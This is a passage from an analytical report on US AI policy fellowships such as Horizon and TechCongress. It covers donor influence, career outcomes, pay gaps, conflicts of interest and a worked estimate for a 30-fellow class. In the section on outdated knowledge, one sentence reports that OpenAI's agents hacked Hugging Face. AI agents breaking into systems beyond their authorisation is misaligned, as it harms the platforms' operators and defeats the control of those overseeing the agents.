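Zwetsloot said that Horizon operates independently of Open Philanthropy, doesn't direct fellows to particular congressional offices and includes people with varied views on catastrophic risk. He did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Horizon has since told the Washington Examiner that it has many donors from across the ideological spectrum and that host organizations alone decide what fellows work on. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that some fellows have published essays criticizing predictions of an AI apocalypse.

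Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, rejected the suggestion of a financial motive. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. Levine also argued that licensing would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller companies, but many AI experts dispute this. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, so the company and the people calling for licenses did not fully agree.

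Most of the host offices that replied stressed that they control their fellows' work. Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator decides policy and that the fellow always works under senior staff. The House Science Committee gave a similar answer. Senator Todd Young's office said that its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office didn't reply.

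Supervision limits what fellows can do alone, but they can still have influence, because a supervisor without technical knowledge may not notice when a briefing leaves out a good counterargument.

Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarized Politico's findings as showing an organization "covertly wielding influence". The word "covertly" is too strong for the fellows' placements, many of which Politico found on Horizon's own website. It was much harder to see how much of Horizon's funding came from the donors.

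Politico and the Washington Examiner both report that the arrangement is legal, citing the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows nonprofits to pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies. Tim Stretton's proposal to keep fellows away from their funders' policy interests would add a restriction. Kevin Kosar had told Bordelon that short-term fellows don't address Congress's underlying problem. In 2026, he told Transformer that privately funded fellowships were broadly positive, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay, but he still asked why Congress doesn't hire such people itself.

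Neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner reported a formal inquiry into Horizon. But the Trump administration has targeted effective altruism. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes attacks from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and from the Pentagon's research chief, who called the ideology "dangerous". Two months earlier, Horizon had listed the Pentagon among its alumni's employers. If managers there now avoid hiring former Horizon fellows, fewer fellows will stay in government, whatever they believe about AI.

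### Telling donors' influence from expert advice

Neither newspaper gives an example of a donor telling a fellow what to recommend. If donors do shape policy through Horizon, they more likely do it by paying for people who already agree with them. To check for this, Horizon could ask applicants which AI risks they consider most important, hide the answers from graders and interviewers, and later compare the answers of those it accepted and rejected.

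Even if Horizon ignored applicants' views when choosing fellows, one view could be overrepresented among them. For example, if 10% of AI experts put catastrophic risk first but 40% of Horizon's applicants did, about 40% of its fellows would too. Who applies depends partly on where people hear about the program. People learned about the 2024 round on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Binghamton advertised the 2027 round to its students, who presumably hold a wider range of views.

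Even if every fellow in a class shared the donors' views, they might not change what offices do. An office that already worries about Chinese chip purchases will look for a fellow who knows about export controls. To judge whether the fellow influenced Banks, it would help to know whether his staff had started on the proposal before the fellow arrived, and whether senators with similar records but no Horizon fellow took similar positions. Before Representative Nathaniel Moran recruited anyone to work only on AI, he introduced a bill requiring AI companies to report dangerous capabilities, as Irwin reported in October 2026. Moran could have had help from other staff or outside groups, but members of Congress evidently don't need a dedicated AI fellow to take up the donors' concerns.

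Comparing programs with different donors would help too. Licensing would be a better test than export controls because it was more contested, while many people outside effective altruism support export controls. If offices with Horizon fellows backed licensing more often than similar offices with TechCongress fellows, and the two groups of offices had held similar positions beforehand, the fellows probably made a difference. But the samples would be small. If six of 15 Horizon offices supported licensing and three of 15 TechCongress offices did, the gap could easily be chance. The comparison would also have to exclude Heinrich and Rounds, since each had a Horizon fellow and a fellow from AAAS's industry-backed cohort at the same time.

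A real difference between the programs could still come from good advice, because a well-informed expert might recommend licensing on the merits. The fellows' memos would be more revealing than the offices' final positions. Experts who disagree about AI risk could grade the memos for factual errors and missing objections, without knowing who wrote them or who paid the fellows. If Horizon fellows explained the case against licensing as fully as other fellows did, they were giving ordinary expert advice, even where their donors liked the conclusion. Stretton's concern would be justified if Horizon fellows regularly left out the objections their donors would least like an office to hear, even though nobody had told them what to write.

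## Which findings carry over to AI policy fellowships

TechCongress's conversion rate is the best available guide for AI fellows who serve in Congress. The 30-point effect on government employment is a good guide only for fellowships that lead directly to a government job, and most AI fellowships don't. AI fellows also differ from earlier fellows in ways that could change the results. Companies in their field pay far more than government, their technical knowledge goes out of date quickly, and returning to their field often means joining a company that Congress is trying to oversee.

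### The effect on government employment

The fellows that Linos and colleagues studied already worked in government positions, the kind of job the study counted as a success, and some agencies could hire them directly when their fellowships ended.

The US Digital Corps works similarly. One of its 2022 fellows became a data scientist at the State Department, according to GSA, which runs the program. But a Horizon fellow in a Senate office is on Horizon's payroll and has to find a vacancy before the funding ends. For that fellow, the 12 to 14 points found in programs that didn't lead straight to a job are a safer estimate than 30.

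Think-tank placements, the only kind open to Horizon's junior fellows, differ even more from the programs in the study. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes fellows who spent June to August in Washington on a supervised research project about AI governance. Such a fellowship could even make fellows less likely to work in government. For example, a rejected finalist might apply to a federal agency, while the chosen fellow takes a research job at the host think tank. The fellowship would then have brought the fellow into policy work but kept them out of government.

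Stanford's summer fellowship for technology students places them in both government offices and think tanks. Stanford HAI's *AI, Ethics, and Public Service* (2023) profiles three of the nine students in the program's first class. Liana Keesing went to the Senate homeland security committee and was still working for it that November. Regina Ta went to the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and kept working with co-authors there after leaving Washington. Of the two, only Keesing was working in government. Three profiles chosen by the program can't show how often fellows keep working with their hosts or work in government afterward.

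Linos's explanation of the effect should also apply to AI specialists, who face the same slow and confusing federal hiring process. Linos also told Harvard Kennedy School that fellowships confer prestige, which is less certain for AI programs. A Horizon fellowship may impress a think tank but count against an applicant at the Pentagon, whose leaders have attacked the movement behind Horizon's early funding.

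### TechCongress as a base rate

Outside funders pay for TechCongress fellows, Horizon's congressional fellows and AAAS's AI cohort, so an office needs room in its own budget to keep a fellow after the fellowship ends. The 24% and 27% that TechCongress reported in 2025 are therefore a better starting point for AI fellows in Congress than AAAS's "about half", which mostly describes people who served in agencies.

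The jobs that TechCongress fellows get are rarely only about AI. Of the five fellows who joined the congressional staff in 2025, TechCongress lists AI in the portfolios of two. The other three cover subjects such as defense technology, telecommunications and trade. Connor Sandagata, one of the two who cover AI, advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and permits for data centers. An AI specialist who is willing to learn telecommunications policy probably has a better chance of staying in Congress than one who isn't.

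TechCongress may become a poorer guide for AI programs as it recruits more widely. In its early years it looked for people with science or engineering degrees or experience, according to Khan, but it has since accepted journalists, geneticists and economists. It now focuses on climate and energy, government innovation, and how the government funds and uses science. If climate specialists convert at a different rate from AI specialists, the overall conversion rate will become less relevant to AI programs each year.

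TechCongress's figure of two-thirds of alumni working in the "public sector" is not a suitable base rate. In a post about a 2025 conference, TechCongress describes the same share as working in "the public sector and social impact spaces", which presumably includes nonprofits.

### Long-run careers and host-office ratings

The older programs' records of where alumni end up are less useful, because no AI fellowship is old enough to have a comparable record. Horizon began only in 2022, and former fellows can take 15 years to reach senior posts.

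Some fellows rise much faster. Jessica Tuchman Mathews, one of AAAS's first fellows in 1973, was running global issues for President Carter's National Security Council within four years of finishing her doctorate, according to 80,000 Hours. She had worked for Representative Mo Udall, who ran against Carter for the Democratic nomination and later recommended her to him. An AI fellow could have similar luck with a presidential candidate in 2028, but one such case wouldn't show how fellows' careers usually go.

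Former Knauss fellows were about as likely to work in academia as in business. Former AI fellows who leave government are likely to go into business much more often than academia, because most AI specialists work in business.

AI programs should find it easy to get high ratings from host offices, because an office with nobody else who understands AI will welcome almost any competent help. Like the USAID ratings, these ratings wouldn't show whether fellows changed decisions.

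Specific accounts of what fellows did are more useful. On her first day, Keesing suggested that the Senate committee hold a hearing on how the government buys AI, and it agreed. The committee already held regular hearings on AI and might have covered the subject anyway, but the account at least identifies a decision and the person who proposed it.

### What AI companies pay

OpenAI's 110 UK staff received an average of about £2.3 million each in 2025, up from £1.1 million the year before, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*. About two-thirds of this was in shares, but salaries alone averaged roughly £790,000. Hale (2026) reported in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year. This is about 15 times the TechCongress stipend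 of $78,000 and nine times the $130,000 that Horizon offers its standard fellows. No congressional office or federal agency pays its staff close to that much.

Few AI fellows give up that much. *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that AI researchers receive the highest pay in the London office, which also employs people in sales, marketing and government affairs. The lawyers, doctors and historians among Horizon's fellows couldn't get research jobs at OpenAI, so the relevant comparison for them is the pay of a company's policy staff. An average dominated by researchers is a poor guide to that pay.

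Pay probably affects who applies more than it affects who stays. People who accept $78,000 to work in Congress have already decided that money isn't their main consideration. But they can get better offers after a year in Washington, because knowing how a Senate committee works makes them more valuable to a company's policy team.

Horizon appears to be responding to competition for experienced people. It raised its standard salary by 15%, from $113,000 for the 2026 class (according to Grantable) to $130,000 for 2027. It raised pay for junior fellows by only 4%, from $75,000 to $78,000.

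Very few new AI PhDs in North America go straight into government. In 2023, Stanford's Daniel Zhang put the share at less than 1%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 1.96% for 2024, up from a low of 0.7% in 2021, compared with 62.75% who went into industry and 31.59% who went into academia. The report's underlying counts imply that the number entering government rose from two people in 2021 to nine out of 459 in 2024.

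Even if only one in fifty new AI PhDs enters government, a fellow with an AI PhD who does so may have done it without the program, because people who apply for a policy fellowship aren't typical AI PhDs. In the causal study, 57% of the finalists worked in government at some point. The share of fellows with AI PhDs who would have entered government without the fellowship is presumably between those two figures, and only data on AI finalists could narrow it down.

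Industry's share fell from 77% in 2022 to about 63% in 2024, while academia's nearly doubled, so some AI researchers do take lower-paid jobs when they can get them.

### How quickly knowledge dates

A marine scientist who joined NOAA after a fellowship could use much of the same expertise ten years later, but an AI specialist's technical knowledge may be out of date much sooner. According to Irwin, OpenAI revealed in the summer of 2026 that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A staffer who had left AI research in 2023 would have had no first-hand experience of systems that could do this.

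Knowledge of AI policy can become outdated quickly too. Avi Gupta, another of Stanford's first fellows, spent the summer of 2023 at the White House budget office. When generative AI became a priority while he was there, he helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Rapid change in AI strengthens the case for circulation. If an office mainly needs someone who has recently worked with the newest models, a new fellow each year may serve it better than a former fellow who has been on staff for five years. A low conversion rate would then be less of a failure than the entry-route view implies.

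Fellows in Congress learn which committee controls a bill and what a member can realistically get passed, and this knowledge stays current longer than their technical knowledge. An office could get both by keeping a former fellow on staff to handle the politics and hosting new fellows for current technical advice.

### Returning to an AI company

A physicist who goes back to a university after a year working in the Senate seldom has much to gain from the laws they worked on. But most new AI PhDs go into industry, so an AI researcher who returns to their field may well join a company their host office was trying to regulate.

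This conflict will become more serious in 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), written by the law firm WilmerHale to advise its clients, predicts that the new Congress will ask how developers test their models before release and monitor them afterward. A fellow who drafts those questions while hoping for a job at one of the developers has a reason to make them easier. TechCongress's refusal of corporate money doesn't address this, because the conflict comes from a prospective employer rather than a funder.

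Companies evidently value people who know government. OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former UK chancellor, in December 2025 to lead its work with national governments. Osborne was never a fellow, but a company that recruits former ministers has similar reasons to recruit people who have just helped write AI bills.

Fellows who come from AI companies may also own shares in them. Wilson (2026) reported in *AI liquidity* that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion. Fellows still gain when the company's value rises unless they sold all their shares before starting the fellowship. Programs could require fellows to disclose their holdings and either sell them or avoid work that affects the company.

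Preventing conflicts over future jobs is harder. A program could bar fellows from joining a major AI developer for a year after they finish, but that might deter people who want to return to AI research, who have the most current knowledge. A milder rule would require fellows to tell their supervisor when they start talking to a company about a job, and to stop working on matters that affect that company. The supervisor would have to enforce this, and might lose the office's only AI expert partway through work on a bill.

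The conflict also affects how to interpret a retention rate. A program that counts "policy roles" could include a former fellow who joins OpenAI's government affairs team, since that job is policy work. AI programs should report jobs at AI companies separately because both supporters and critics would want to know the number.

### Dependence on a few funders

About 30 scientific societies, as well as federal agencies, sponsor STPF, so it can survive the loss of any one sponsor. TechCongress limits how much of its budget can come from any single funder. It usually gives the limit as 25%, but gives it as 20% on a job board.

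A program that relies on one or two donors is more fragile. If a donor loses interest after five years, the program may close before anyone can find out where its alumni are after 15 years. Political pressure on donors could have the same effect. In *2026 US Midterm Elections and the Impact on Philanthropy and Nonprofits* (2026), WilmerHale expects Congress to keep scrutinizing foundations and nonprofits, especially over foreign funding and work in China.

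### Demand for AI staff

Congress will have more AI work in 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, and it expects the Democratic majorities to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas to examine chip exports, military uses of AI and cybersecurity. The firm advises companies on investigations, so it has an interest in predicting more of them, but candidates of both parties did campaign on AI.

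More AI policy work doesn't necessarily create more jobs. Irwin reports that other House members are likely to follow Representative Nathaniel Moran in hiring someone to work only on AI. But Moran calls the position a fellowship and is hiring for the two-year 120th Congress, so even this post may be temporary.

The change of majority will also affect which fellows can stay. The majority party hires most committee staff, including most of the AI experts. A fellow who worked for committee Democrats in 2026 may find several openings in January, while an equally good fellow with committee Republicans competes for fewer jobs. TechCongress places equal numbers with each party, so its overall conversion rate could stay about the same even if the rate for each party changed a great deal.

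The executive branch may need more expertise even as hiring stays weak. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how staffing changes have affected the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and how cuts have weakened the federal cybersecurity agency. Both could presumably use AI fellows but may not be able to hire them.

State governments also need AI expertise. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). An Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). State officials will need people who can understand the reports. Republicans in Congress had planned to override state AI laws,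 but the midterm results disrupted those plans, according to Rijo's *Democrats win Congress* (2026).

Neither TechCongress nor Horizon offers a direct route into state government. California's state science fellowship may be a better model for meeting this demand.

### An example with 30 AI fellows

Suppose that a new program recruits 30 AI fellows. Applying each of the main figures gives very different results.

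| Figure used | Fellows out of 30 | What the number estimates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–27%, from TechCongress | 7 or 8 | Permanent congressional staff | All 30 serve in Congress, and offices hire them as often as TechCongress fellows |
| About 50%, from AAAS | 15 | People in policy work when the fellowship ends | AI fellows make choices like those of STPF fellows, most of whom serve in agencies |
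| Over 90%, from Horizon | At least 27 | People in full-time policy or government jobs, including at think tanks | All 30 finish, and Horizon's early results continue |
| 30 points, from Linos and colleagues | 9 | People in government the next year who would not otherwise be there | The fellowship changes careers as much as the four programs in the study did |

The first three rows count where fellows go, whatever the reason. All three could be true of the same class if 27 fellows took policy jobs by Horizon's definition, 15 of those jobs met a stricter definition, and eight of those 15 were congressional staff positions.

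The nine in the last row is the difference between the number of fellows who work in government and the number who would have without the program. If 15 of the 30 fellows work in government the year after the fellowship, an effect of 30 percentage points means that about six of the 15 would have been there anyway. The estimate compares two groups, so it can't identify which fellows changed course. The nine also can't be added to the seven or eight congressional staff, because some of the same people may be in both counts.

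The most doubtful assumption is that the full 30 points apply. If the 30 fellows have to find new jobs when their term ends, an effect of 12 to 14 points is more likely, or about four additional people in government.

The estimate of seven or eight also depends on where the fellows serve. If only 15 of the 30 go to Congress, with ten in agencies and five at think tanks, about four would become permanent congressional staff at TechCongress's rate. Even with all 30 in Congress and a true rate of 27%, chance alone could easily produce any number from four to 13, so a program that reported four conversions one year and 12 the next might not have changed.

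Money could raise the number of fellows who get staff jobs in Congress. Moore estimates that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows want to stay there, so if everyone who wanted a staff job got one, about 20 of the 30 fellows would have one.

The cost per fellow depends heavily on which fellows a donor counts. At Horizon's standard salary, the 30 fellows would cost $3.9 million in base pay for a year. That is about $144,000 for each of the 27 who end up in policy work, but about $430,000 for each person the fellowship added to government if there are nine such people, and nearly $1 million if there are four. These figures exclude the value of the fellows' work during the year itself, which could be most of the benefit for an office with no other AI expert.
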